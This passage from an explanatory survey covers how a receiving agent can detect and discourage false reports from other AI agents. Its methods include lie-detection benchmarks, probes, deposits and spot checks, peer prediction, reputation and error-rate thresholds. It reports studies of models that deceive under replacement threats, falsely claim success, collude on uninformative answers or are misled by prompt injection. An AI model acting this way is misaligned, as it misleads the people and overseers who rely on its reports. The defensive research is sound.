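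- *Role-play.* One test casts the model as a guard who must tell the President whether secret documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also wrote stage directions for its character. It may have treated the exchange as fiction.
- *Changed beliefs.* When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept to this identity under questioning. The prompt may have changed what it believed instead of making it lie.

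Benchmarks can also have more basic errors. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers both prompted and trained lies, and detectors performed near chance in many of its settings. One setting uses questions about hazardous subjects and labels a wrong answer a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers marked as correct for one of the tested models. The checker disagreed with 34% of them in the samples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled as honest. The checker can also be wrong, but poor results in this setting may be partly due to incorrect labels.

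Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that a model knows to be false, which avoids deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this requirement restricts tests to lies that some method can already expose.

Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method useful for current models, but it labels any deception not mentioned in the reasoning as honest. A detector that catches such a deception is then wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

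A third option is to study falsehoods that nobody created for the test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used models that give false answers on politically censored subjects. They found that asking the same model to classify its own answer worked well, while probes were faster and needed less compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of at least 98% on such answers for all but the smallest model. They tested only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so the result doesn't cover ambiguous ones.

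To decide on a refund, the payments agent needs to know whether claims like this one are false, which doesn't require labels for intent. It can get labels for falsehood by auditing past claims. A greater problem with a probe is that it would miss sincere errors. If a prompt injection convinced the sender that Alice had approved the refund, the sender would believe its own claim, and even a perfect probe would raise no alarm.

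## Making false reports unprofitable

A receiver that can't check every claim can still discourage false reports by penalizing them, as long as it can find out the truth about some claims. Records, witnesses and detectors supply evidence about one report at a time, so the payments agent needs new evidence for each refund. A penalty can influence the sender earlier, when it decides what to report. If the penalty works, fewer false reports arrive and the base rate p falls, even for claims the receiver never examines.

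### Spot checks and stakes

Suppose the receiver checks a random share c of reports, and its checks are always right. A false report gains the sender g if it goes unchecked. If the receiver checks it, the sender gains nothing and loses a stake S, which is money it deposited beforehand. On average, a false report therefore brings the sender

(1 − c) × g − c × S

Compared with an honest report, which gains and loses nothing here, lying doesn't pay when

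S > g(1 − c) / c

With c = 5% and g = 100, the stake must exceed 1,900. It must exceed 400 if the receiver checks 20% of reports, and 9,900 if it checks 1%. For the $120 refund, the stake must exceed $2,280 if the chance of a check is 5%.

The receiver should choose which reports to check only after they arrive, so that the sender can't know in advance which false reports will go unchecked. Each report also needs its own deposit, because a sender can profit by making many false reports under a single deposit. Suppose a sender makes 20 false reports at once, all covered by one deposit of 1,900. On average, it earns 1,900 from the reports that go unchecked. It has a 64% chance of losing the deposit, which is an average loss of about 1,220, so its average net gain is about 680.

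Stakes can also reduce honest errors. If 5% of an agent's reports are wrong, a stake of 1,900 costs its operator an average of 4.75 per report. The operator would save money by spending less than that per report on a better model or an extra check that removed the errors. This matters because Li and colleagues found very little sign of planned lies among the false claims in their simulated businesses.

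### What honest senders lose

Real checks sometimes flag true reports, and an honest sender then loses its stake. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Honesty pays at least as well as lying when

S ≥ g(1 − cd) / (c(d − f))

At that stake, an honest sender loses c × f × S per report on average. With c = 5% and g = 100, the figures are:

| Check | Smallest stake | Average loss per honest report |
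|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,900 | 0 |
| d = 0.87, f = 0.022 (close to FaithDetector's rates) | about 2,260 | about 2.5 |
| d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | about 2,390 | about 12 |

With the last check, an honest sender that earns less than 12 per report is better off leaving. Checking fewer reports hardly reduces the loss, because the stake has to rise as the share of reports checked falls. At c = 1%, the loss is still about 12. The receiver could pay every sender a fee to cover the loss, or examine a flagged report more carefully before taking the stake.

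### Paying others to look for errors

The receiver doesn't have to do the checking itself. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol that pays anyone who exposes a false result:

1. Someone publishes a task, and an agent called the solver posts a bond and carries it out.
2. The solver publishes its result with supporting evidence, which opens a challenge window.
3. If nobody objects in time, the result stands and the solver gets its bond back.
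4. Anyone who finds an error can post a bond and present the evidence. A verifier, or a panel of them, then rules for one side.
5. The ruling opens a new challenge window. If someone contests it, a new verifier decides, and this continues until a ruling stands unopposed.

Verifiers also post bonds, which they can lose for a wrong ruling. The later rounds partly protect an honest solver from a mistaken verifier.

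The protocol's central condition is B > F / P, where B is the solver's bond, F is the cost of showing that the result is wrong, and P is the estimated probability that it is wrong. If checking costs 20 and one result in ten is wrong, the bond must exceed 200 for a challenger to expect to gain more than it spends.

Shi and Joo conclude that truth-telling is strictly dominant, meaning it is the solver's best choice whatever the others do. That doesn't follow from the condition, which leaves out what the solver gains by lying. With a bond of 250 and a lie worth 1,000, lying is profitable unless the chance of a successful challenge exceeds 80%. They also use the same symbol, P, for the probability that an error exists and the probability that someone challenges it, though these can move in opposite directions. If solvers become honest, the probability of an error falls, challengers no longer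 find it worthwhile to look, and lying becomes safe again. Shi and Joo partly recognise this problem and suggest subsidising challengers where errors seem unlikely.

Their only evidence is incentive arguments, with no implementation, simulation or test. These arguments assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost. Alice could challenge a false claim that she approved a refund if she hears about it before the challenge window closes, but a stranger would have no evidence to show the verifier.

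### Scoring one report against another

When it is impractical to establish the truth, *peer prediction* can reward a sender according to how its report relates to other senders' reports. Economists developed the method for surveys and ratings, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models.

Their method scores one agent, the source, with the help of another agent, the target, and a third model, the expert. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after it reads the source's answer. The source's score is

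log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Every participant is scored as source with every other participant as target, and the scores are added up, without using the correct answer at any step.

Suppose two agents each read the support channel and correctly understand whether Alice approved 80% of the time, with independent errors. Approval and refusal are equally likely. Before reading the source's report, the expert gives a "yes" from the target a probability of 50%. After a "yes" from the source, this rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. With natural logarithms, the source scores log(0.68 / 0.5) = 0.31 if the target agrees and log(0.32 / 0.5) = −0.45 if it doesn't. If the target is honest, the source's average score depends on its strategy:

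| What the source reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| What it understood | +0.07 |
| Always "yes" | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what it understood | −0.21 |

If the target is honest, the source's best strategy here is to be honest too. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Qiu and colleagues prove this for agents and experts that have the same prior beliefs. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when these beliefs differ, if there are enough agents and experts.

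### Peer prediction with language models

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge instead recovered less.

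A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Surprisingly, they did this better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Language-model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

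The claimed resistance to stronger models therefore refers to models stronger than the *expert*. The honest participants were usually as capable as the deceptive ones. The main deception tests used participants of at most 27 billion parameters, and the 405-billion-parameter model appeared only in a test of whether larger models earned higher scores.

The results also vary widely between pairings of expert and participant. Across 36 pairings, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller experts weren't consistently better in that comparison, since the best result came from an expert larger than the participants. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation between scores and correctness of 0.19 for a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 for one with 7 billion, so a receiver that chose the larger expert would have tended to reward wrong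 answers.

Deceptive agents can also outscore honest ones if there are enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened once half the group was deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

These experiments used exam questions, typically answered with 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning. That gives the expert much more to evaluate than a bare "Alice approved". Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80 across domains), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

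### Agreement without information

Peer prediction has other equilibria besides honesty. If every agent always says "yes", no single agent gains by reading the channel, because a more informative report won't help predict the others' reports. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*. Designers of peer prediction have tried to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium, and Qiu and colleagues prove that their rule does so in a model where each agent has only one private piece of information.

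*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why that assumption matters. Students who grade one another's essays can judge the quality, which takes effort, or glance at the length. If they all grade by length, they agree with one another while doing almost no work.

The two agents in the support channel could do the same with order numbers, saying "yes" for even numbers and "no" for odd ones, so that they always agree. With the expert's original probabilities, each would score 0.31 every time, more than four times the average for honest reports. If the expert learned the pattern, the score would rise to log(1 / 0.5) = 0.69. The agents would also not need to read the channel, and the payments agent would learn nothing about Alice.

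Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result covers mechanisms that pay agents solely according to their reports and work without advance knowledge of how the agents' information is distributed. If careful observation takes effort, every such mechanism has some settings in which all agents prefer an uninformative equilibrium to the honest one.

They then suppose that the receiver can sometimes buy a trusted report, such as a teaching assistant's grade. One option is to pay agents for matching the trusted report when there is one, and by peer prediction otherwise. A simpler option replaces peer prediction with a fixed payment. The simpler scheme makes careful honesty each agent's best choice *whatever the others do*. It needs a share of checks equal to

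cost of careful observation / extra reward for it when checked

If reading the channel reduces an agent's payoff by 1, and a careful reader's payoff is 20 higher than a guesser's when checked, the receiver has to check 5% of reports to offset the loss from reading.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for every mechanism of this kind they knew of, the hybrid needs at least as many checks as a fixed payment does, even though it offers a weaker guarantee. The hybrid has to move a whole group out of an equilibrium in which each agent earns rewards for agreeing. With a fixed payment, an agent's earnings don't depend on the other agents' reports, so the agents have nothing to coordinate.

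Their proofs assume that trusted reports are noisy but unbiased and that the receiver doesn't mind how much it gives out in rewards. A payments agent that can ask Alice about one refund in twenty should therefore prefer spot checks. The case for peer prediction is stronger when no trusted report is available, the situation Qiu and colleagues consider for models that surpass human evaluators. The evidence on how people behave under peer prediction is mixed. Some studies that Gao and colleagues cite found honest reporting, and another found that participants settled on uninformative answers.

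### Reputation and the market for lemons

A good reputation works like a stake if the sender would lose future business when the receiver catches it lying. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, examines what happens without one. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets, such as the used car market, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good cars leave, the average falls, and more sellers leave.

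Agent directories have the same problem, because a careful agent and a careless one can publish identical descriptions of their skills. If callers can't tell them apart, an operator gains nothing by paying for reliability. Mittal proves that honest advertising can persist if an agent loses more by overclaiming than it gains in extra business. Callers can increase that loss by setting tasks whose answers they already know, asking for test results that others can reproduce, remembering outcomes, or requiring a stake.

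Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which careless providers are right 55% of the time and careful ones 92%. Without checks, the market's reliability falls to 55% within a few rounds. When overclaiming costs providers 1.5 times what they gain from it, reliability stays near 92%. The simulation contains no language models, and Mittal chose every provider's reliability and cost, so it shows how the theory works but gives no evidence about real agent markets.

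### Learning whom to believe

To use reputation, a receiver has to learn from past dealings. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are poor at this by default. The researchers trained small models on tasks that showed the past answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong, followed by a new question with both peers' answers. After training, the models did well. The researchers then reversed the peers' roles on the new question only, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. Accuracy changed little, though it should have fallen sharply if the models relied on the peers' history. The models had based their answers mostly on the peers' new answers, not on their records.

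In the researchers' two-step remedy, the model first sees only the history and either writes a profile of each peer or names the most trustworthy one. It then gets its own assessment of the peers, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. This forces it to form a view of the peers before a persuasive answer can influence it.

The main tests used four peers and five past questions. In the adversarial version, three peers gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. On science questions where the model saw only the peers' final answers, the two-step method raised the accuracy of Qwen 3-4B, a small model, from 47.5% without history to 67.5%, and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 90% to 100%. These tests had only 40 questions, so Gemini's gain was four answers. When the peers were ordinary models not set up to give wrong answers, the benefits were smaller and some models did worse.

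The history in these tests doesn't show which past answers were correct, so the model has to work that out from its own knowledge, which it can do for many exam questions. But the payments agent can't tell from old messages which approvals were genuine, so it would need audited outcomes to build a useful history.

### Brand names in place of records

Agents may also judge a subagent by its name instead of its record. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that assign parts of a task to subagents and decide whose advice to follow. In each of 1,890 tasks, one of four subagents had a harmful or careless goal. The researchers could change a subagent's displayed model name, tier or family without changing the actual model.

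The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the display truthfully showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, and in 74.6% when the display reversed this. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined the action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe, the set of subagents changes along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

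When one subagent gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in an average of 72.0% of cases across 16 combinations of orchestrator and supporting software.

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, on three software platforms. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, though harmful outcomes rose slightly on two of the platforms. Proving that the labels were genuine increased harmful outcomes on all three platforms, and the largest rise was from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. A verified name seems to have made the orchestrator more trusting, even though it gave no information about the subagent's work.

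To look up a sender's audited record without seeing the model's brand, the receiver could identify the sender by a random account number.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

A sender can report honestly on a hundred small refunds and then invent approval for a large one. Zhou and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this. When they reversed the peers' reliability after a model had built its profiles, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The researchers also warn about trusted peers that later fail or come under someone else's control.

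The stake formula suggests a limit on how much a reputation should count. Suppose a sender expects to earn 2,000 from future dealings and would lose all of it if caught lying. With 5% of reports checked and no deposit, the risk of that loss deters lies worth up to 2,000 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 105. If a lie would be worth more, the report needs a deposit or a higher chance of a check, however long the sender's honest record. A sender that plans to leave has no future earnings to lose, so only a deposit would deter it.

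The receiver should therefore keep checking trusted senders at random. It should also check more often when a sender's model changes, since an operator can replace a reliable model without intending to deceive. Mittal proposes that earlier evidence expire when the model's version changes, but this depends on the operator announcing the change.

An independent check at the point of action limits the damage from misplaced trust. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) fed the same false testimony to simple simulated agents in a mining settlement. Agents that trusted the source wasted about 900 actions per run, while those that distrusted it wasted none. A ledger compared every attempted action with the actual state of the simulated world and refused all 5,455 attempts that followed from the falsehood. The experiment had only three runs per condition and no agent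 that tried to get around the ledger. Similarly, a false belief about Alice would do less harm in the payments agent's case if the payment system checked her approval itself.

### Penalties for agents that can be copied

A language-model agent usually owns no money, and its operator can delete it and start an identical copy within seconds. Any financial penalty therefore falls on the operator. The penalty can still deter false reports if the operator controls how the agent behaves and can't avoid paying.

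Reputation is a weaker penalty than a deposit when senders can replace their identities. If a new identity costs $10, a sender with a bad record can start again for $10. The receiver can give newcomers only small tasks until they earn trust, but this also holds back honest newcomers. Operators can also create many identities that vouch for one another, and Mittal accepts that no remedy for this is complete. A deposit penalizes even a sender that disappears, because the receiver already holds the money. The receiver must hold it until the truth is likely to come out, which for a refund might be when the merchant next reconciles its accounts.

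If an attacker compromises an agent through prompt injection, the attacker gets the $120 and the agent's operator loses the stake. The stake therefore won't deter the attacker, however large it is, but it gives the operator a reason to protect the agent.

Penalties can also change the agent through training. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the peer-prediction score determined which answers the training reinforced, so the penalty didn't depend on the model valuing money or its own survival. Copying the model then helps, since every copy inherits the change.

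Merely telling an agent about a penalty may do harm. In Xu and colleagues' tests, models deceived far more often when the task included an inducement such as a threat of replacement. An agent that expects a penalty for failure has a reason to report success. The operator should therefore penalize an admission of failure less than a false claim of success.

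## How many false alarms a receiver can afford

A receiver could catch every false report by rejecting everything, or avoid every false alarm by accepting everything. The four views lead to different trade-offs between these extremes. A receiver that requires attested records rejects honest senders who have none. One that relies on deposits has to keep false alarms rare, because each can make an honest sender lose its deposit. A receiver that scores reports or counts votes can choose its own balance between missed false reports and false alarms.

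### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many checks produce a score, and the receiver decides how high the score must be to count as an alarm. This cut-off is the *threshold*. A vote works the same way, with the number of "no" answers as the score. Suppose a checker gives each report a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with these invented error rates:

| Flag reports that score at least | Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (f) |
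|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 70 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

A lower threshold catches more false reports but also rejects more true ones. Plotting d against f for every threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. The name comes from radar, where "receiver" means a radio receiver. The curve runs from the point where the check flags nothing (d and f are both 0) to the point where it flags everything (both are 1). A check that guesses at random gives a straight diagonal between these points. The AUROC figures quoted earlier for detectors are the area under this curve, which is about 0.97 for the invented checker.

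Changing the threshold only moves the receiver along the curve. To catch more false reports without raising more false alarms, it needs better evidence or a better way of using the evidence it has.

### What each mistake costs

Let F be the cost of rejecting a true report, M the cost of accepting a false one, and π the probability that the report is false, given everything the receiver knows. Accepting the report costs πM on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − π)F. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

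πM > (1 − π)F, or π > F / (F + M)

Suppose a sender tells the payments agent which warehouse holds a returned item. If the agent acts on a false answer, it wastes a $1 query. If it rejects a true answer, it has to search every warehouse itself, which costs $4. It should therefore reject the answer only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be false.

Suppose nobody can recover the $120 refund if it is paid by mistake, and turning away a genuine request costs $5 in staff time and annoyance. The cut-off is then 5/125, or 4%, so at a base rate of 10% the payments agent should not pay on the sender's word alone. If it could recover 90% of wrongly paid refunds, M would be $12 and the cut-off would rise to 29%, so it could pay without a check.

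The same costs determine the best threshold for a score. Lowering the threshold raises d by some amount Δd and f by some amount Δf. With base rate p, this saves p × Δd × M per report and costs (1 − p) × Δf × F, so it is worthwhile when

Δd / Δf > (F / M) × (1 − p) / p

Some of the disagreement between the four views is therefore about the consequences of errors. Two people who agree about how reliable the evidence is will still disagree about the strict view if one is thinking of an irreversible payment, where it seems obvious, and the other of a warehouse lookup, where it seems absurd.

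### The same check at three base rates

At a threshold of 70, the invented checker has d = 0.93 and f = 0.07. These rates are illustrative, and no study cited here measured them. For 1,000 reports, the results depend heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | False reports flagged | False reports missed | True reports flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 344 | 26 | 44 | 89% |
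| 10% | 93 | 7 | 63 | 60% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 69 | 12% |

The 37% is close to the share of coding agents' reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim. When only 1% of reports are false, the checker is just as accurate, but it flags more true reports than false ones because there are so many more true reports. For even half of its alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.9%.

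An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. At a 1% base rate, an alarm means a 12% chance that the refund request is false, well above the 4% cut-off. At a 10% base rate, an alarm about the warehouse is usually right, with a 60% chance that the answer is false, but this is below the 80% cut-off, so the agent should use the answer anyway. The checker is therefore useless for warehouse questions at that alarm threshold. If only scores of 90 or more count as alarms, an alarm means an 89% chance that the answer is false, so the agent should reject it.

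For 1,000 refund requests, the two kinds of mistake together cost:

| Threshold | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $374 | $3,285 | $12,020 |
| 70 | $431 | $1,155 | $3,329 |
| 40 | $1,250 | $1,245 | $1,232 |

The best threshold falls from 90 to 40 as false requests become more common. Copying a threshold from another system therefore assumes that false requests are equally common in both.

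### Two error rates with similar names

A *false discovery rate* is the share of mistakes among the reports that the check selects, whereas f is a share of the true reports. Researchers differ on which reports count as selected. In *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims by agents in energy networks, the rate is the share of sound claims among those flagged. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), it is the share of false claims among those kept.

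At a threshold of 70 and a base rate of 10%, the hypothetical checker has a false-alarm rate of 7%. Of the 156 reports it flags, 63 (40%) are false alarms, and 7 of the 844 reports it accepts (0.8%) are false. A supplier could honestly advertise any of these three percentages as the checker's error rate.

When false reports become more common, the false-alarm rate stays the same as long as the true reports stay similar, but the false discovery rate (the share of false reports among those accepted) rises. At a base rate of 37% false reports, the false discovery rate rises from 0.8% to 4.2% with the same checker. A receiver that has promised its customers at most 2% would break that promise.

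### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

Both kinds of error rate can come with a statistical guarantee. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits the false-alarm rate when a receiver watches an agent at work. The method starts from a *verifier*, a model that scores the agent's run after every step, and aims to flag runs that will end in a wrong result. This is useful for judging senders that claim success even when they fail.

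Each time the receiver checks the scores, it risks another false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation without correction, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

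Sadhuka and colleagues instead limit the chance of *ever* flagging a successful run:

P(Mₜ > c at any step t | the run succeeds) ≤ α

Here α is the limit, c is the threshold, and Mₜ is the likelihood ratio of all the scores up to step t:

Mₜ = P(scores so far | the run fails) / P(scores so far | the run succeeds)

If the receiver knew this ratio exactly, it could set c = 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the ratio reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long they are. With a 5% limit, the receiver would flag a run once its scores were 20 times as probable for a failing run as for a successful one.

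In practice the receiver has to estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes, and the estimate may be wrong. The method therefore sets the threshold from data:

1. It uses some of the past runs to train a simple classifier that estimates Mₜ at each step.
2. For every *successful* run among the rest, it records the highest value that Mₜ reached.
3. It sets c near the top of these values, with a margin for the chance that the sample is unusual.

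A stricter limit on false alarms requires more data. With the margin that Sadhuka and colleagues use, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the second step, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. With fewer runs, the method meets the limit only by never raising an alarm.

They tested the method on six datasets with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a limit of 40% gave these results:

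| Method | Failing runs flagged (d) | Successful runs flagged (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores, cut-off of 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Verifier's scores, threshold set from data | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| E-valuator | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The first two methods flag a run when any single score falls too low, so they are roughly two points on one ROC curve. A receiver that switched between them at random could get d = 0.55 at f = 0.31, though an intermediate threshold might do better. E-valuator reached d = 0.78 at that false-alarm rate with the same verifier, because it uses the whole sequence of scores.

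The guarantee doesn't make a weak verifier strong. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 2.5, which would raise a base rate of 10% to 22%. Stopping flagged runs early also ends some that would have succeeded. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it saved 16% of the agent's tokens (the units of text it generates) but reduced its accuracy from 57% to 49%.

The limit on false alarms also holds only if new successful runs resemble past ones, which may not be true after an operator changes the agent's model. It doesn't apply to misses, which become more common when a sender learns to avoid the alarm.

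### Limiting errors among accepted claims

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, limit the false discovery rate instead. Several agents assess each claim, and Kostka and Chudziak subtract a penalty that grows with the agents' factual disagreement, whereas many systems would take agreement as a measure of confidence. The penalty can't help when every agent repeats the same error, because the agents then don't disagree.

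They turn the penalized scores into a threshold with *Learn then Test* (2021), a general calibration procedure. Applied to accepted claims, it works roughly as follows. The receiver chooses a limit, such as 2%, and an acceptable chance that the calibration fails, such as 10%. For each candidate threshold, it counts the false claims among the labelled claims that it would accept. It keeps the threshold only if so low a count would have been unlikely had the true rate been above the limit. From the thresholds that pass, it picks the one that accepts the most claims. (If it tests many thresholds, it also needs a correction for the extra chances of a lucky result.)

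For a single threshold, a 2% limit and a 10% chance of failure, the receiver would need at least 114 accepted claims if none were false, or 194 if one were.

At a "risk budget" of 2%, Kostka and Chudziak's method achieved 71.7% recall, compared with 47.4% for naive baselines. If recall means the share of true claims that the system accepts, the method would accept about 645 of 900 true claims and the baselines about 427. The receiver would still reject more than a quarter of true claims to keep false ones below 2%.

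Strict error limits can make a receiver hold back even more. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) includes a simulation that uses Learn then Test to choose which machine-made labels of administrative records to accept. Weighted by the dollars involved, it accepted none of the labels at a 2% limit, 54% at 5% and 98% at 10%. Accepting every label would have produced an average error of 4.9%, just within the 5% limit, but the procedure still held back almost half at that limit because it has to allow for an unrepresentative labelled sample.

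A receiver should also check whether a guarantee applies to its own calibration or only to the average over many calibrations. *Calibration Is Not Verification* tests a method whose guarantee holds only on average, with a target of at least 90% factual answers. The method met the target on only about 60% of individual splits of the data. The guarantee from Learn then Test is more useful to a single receiver because each calibration has a known chance of meeting the target.

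### Holding a report for a further check

Instead of accepting or rejecting a report right away, the receiver can hold it while looking for more evidence, as a careful receiver might do with Ghosh's "unproven" messages. If a further check always finds the truth and adds a loss of H, holding has the lowest expected loss when π lies between H/M and 1 − H/F.

Suppose the payments agent can ask Alice directly, at a cost of $1.50 in effort and delay. It should pay if the probability that the request is false is below 1.25%, reject if it is above 70%, and ask her if it is between the two. At a 10% base rate of false requests and a threshold of 70, the agent would pay when there is no alarm and ask Alice when there is one.

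Holding a request helps most when alarms are usually false. If the receiver asks Alice after each alarm instead of rejecting the request, the total cost of 1,000 requests falls from $1,155 to $1,074 at a 10% base rate, and from $431 to about $202 at 1%. At 1%, the threshold of 70 also becomes cheaper than 90, because a false alarm costs $1.50 instead of $5.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues) builds this choice into a debate between agents. After each round, the system finds past debates that reached a similar state and calculates a cautious lower estimate of how often the answer was right. It acts if the estimate is high enough and can otherwise pass the case to a person.

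More discussion between the same agents isn't necessarily a useful check. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed questions on which agents initially disagreed. The agents had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 14.2% of these questions after one round of debate, and to 23.9% after three. Asking Alice is better because she has evidence that the agents lack.

Besides making the receiver wait, a delayed check can make errors worse. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a group whose members keep exchanging claims while a check is under way. By the time a correction arrives, the group may have already fixed part of the error, so a strong correction can push beliefs too far the other way. With a delay of two rounds, the slowest-changing errors start to swing back and forth by growing amounts if each correction exceeds about 62% of the old error. With a delay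 of five rounds, the limit is about 28%.

This result comes from a simple linear model, and the evidence that language-model agents behave this way is weak. In an exploratory analysis, five of six models made more variable errors when the delay was longer, but a separate study with 400 factual questions was inconclusive. A receiver can avoid much of the problem by waiting until the check is complete before passing on a claim or acting on it.

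Holding reports can also hide a check's weakness. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark for systems that test their own scientific claims, found that models often answered "Uncertain" to avoid a wrong classification, which greatly increased the number of true claims they failed to confirm. A receiver that holds nearly every report can have a very low false discovery rate, so evaluators should also look at how many reports it held and for how long.

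### When agents distrust honest advice

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, measured both kinds of mistake in a simulation of travel around New York. Each of 150 "Blue" agents tries to reach a destination while avoiding billboards, and 100 "Red" agents try to talk them into passing one. The agents don't know who is who. Two pairs of measures describe how Blue agents respond to advice:

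- *Gullibility* is the share of Red suggestions to visit a billboard that a Blue agent follows on its next move. *Resistance* is the share it doesn't follow.
- *Trust efficacy* is the share of safe suggestions from other Blue agents that it follows. *Over-refusal* is the share it doesn't follow.

Resistance thus corresponds to d and over-refusal to f. The researchers trained the agents over several rounds, with these results before training and in two of the later runs:

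| | Resistance | Over-refusal | Reached destination | Passed a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.5% | 88.2% | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Run 8 | 93.9% | 83.1% | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Run 10 | 92.7% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 76.0% |

The agents resisted 93.5% of dishonest advice, but they also disregarded 88.2% of honest advice. They were only 1.06 times as likely to refuse dishonest advice as honest advice, and training raised this ratio to no more than 1.13 in the two later runs. Some over-refusal is harmless, since an agent may know a better route than the one another agent suggests. But agents that treat honest and dishonest advice almost alike benefit little from honest companions.

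Resisting most single suggestions also didn't protect agents well over a whole journey. Of the Blue agents that rejected a malicious suggestion at first, 84.6% were eventually manipulated. The payments agent faces a similar risk if senders can resubmit rejected requests. If d = 0.93 and the checks are independent, a false request has a 52% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries.

Run 8 had the fewest agents passing billboards and run 10 had the most arrivals, so the better policy depends on how much weight a billboard visit gets relative to an arrival. Sinha and colleagues weight them equally, which favours run 10. Run 8 would be better if a billboard visit were more than about 2.4 times as bad as an arrival is good. The evidence for either policy is weak, because the runs differ by only eight agents in billboard visits and 19 in arrivals, and all the agents use the same small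 model.

### The data needed to set a threshold

A receiver can work with rough estimates of some figures. With the refund costs above, 70 is the best of the invented checker's three thresholds at any base rate from about 1.2% to 11%. At a base rate of 10%, it is the best for any F from about $4.40 to $44. To choose a threshold, the payments agent therefore needs to know whether false requests are closer to 1% or 5%, but not whether they are 5% or 6%.

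The receiver can estimate the check's error rates from the same random audit as the base rate, as long as the audit includes reports the check cleared. If the receiver investigates only alarms, it learns how many of them are right but not how many false reports the check missed. It also has to follow up some rejected requests, because a genuine customer who gives up after being rejected leaves no sign of the mistake.

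The false-alarm rate f is fairly easy to estimate. If a check flags none of 300 true reports, the receiver can be 95% confident that f is below about 1%. The detection rate d is much harder to estimate because doing so requires false reports. If a check catches 93 of 100 false reports, the 95% interval for d runs from about 86% to 97%. Finding those 100 takes about 1,000 audits if 10% of reports are false, and 10,000 if 1% are. The receiver could plant false reports of its own, but they would measure d only for the kinds of falsehood it thought to invent.

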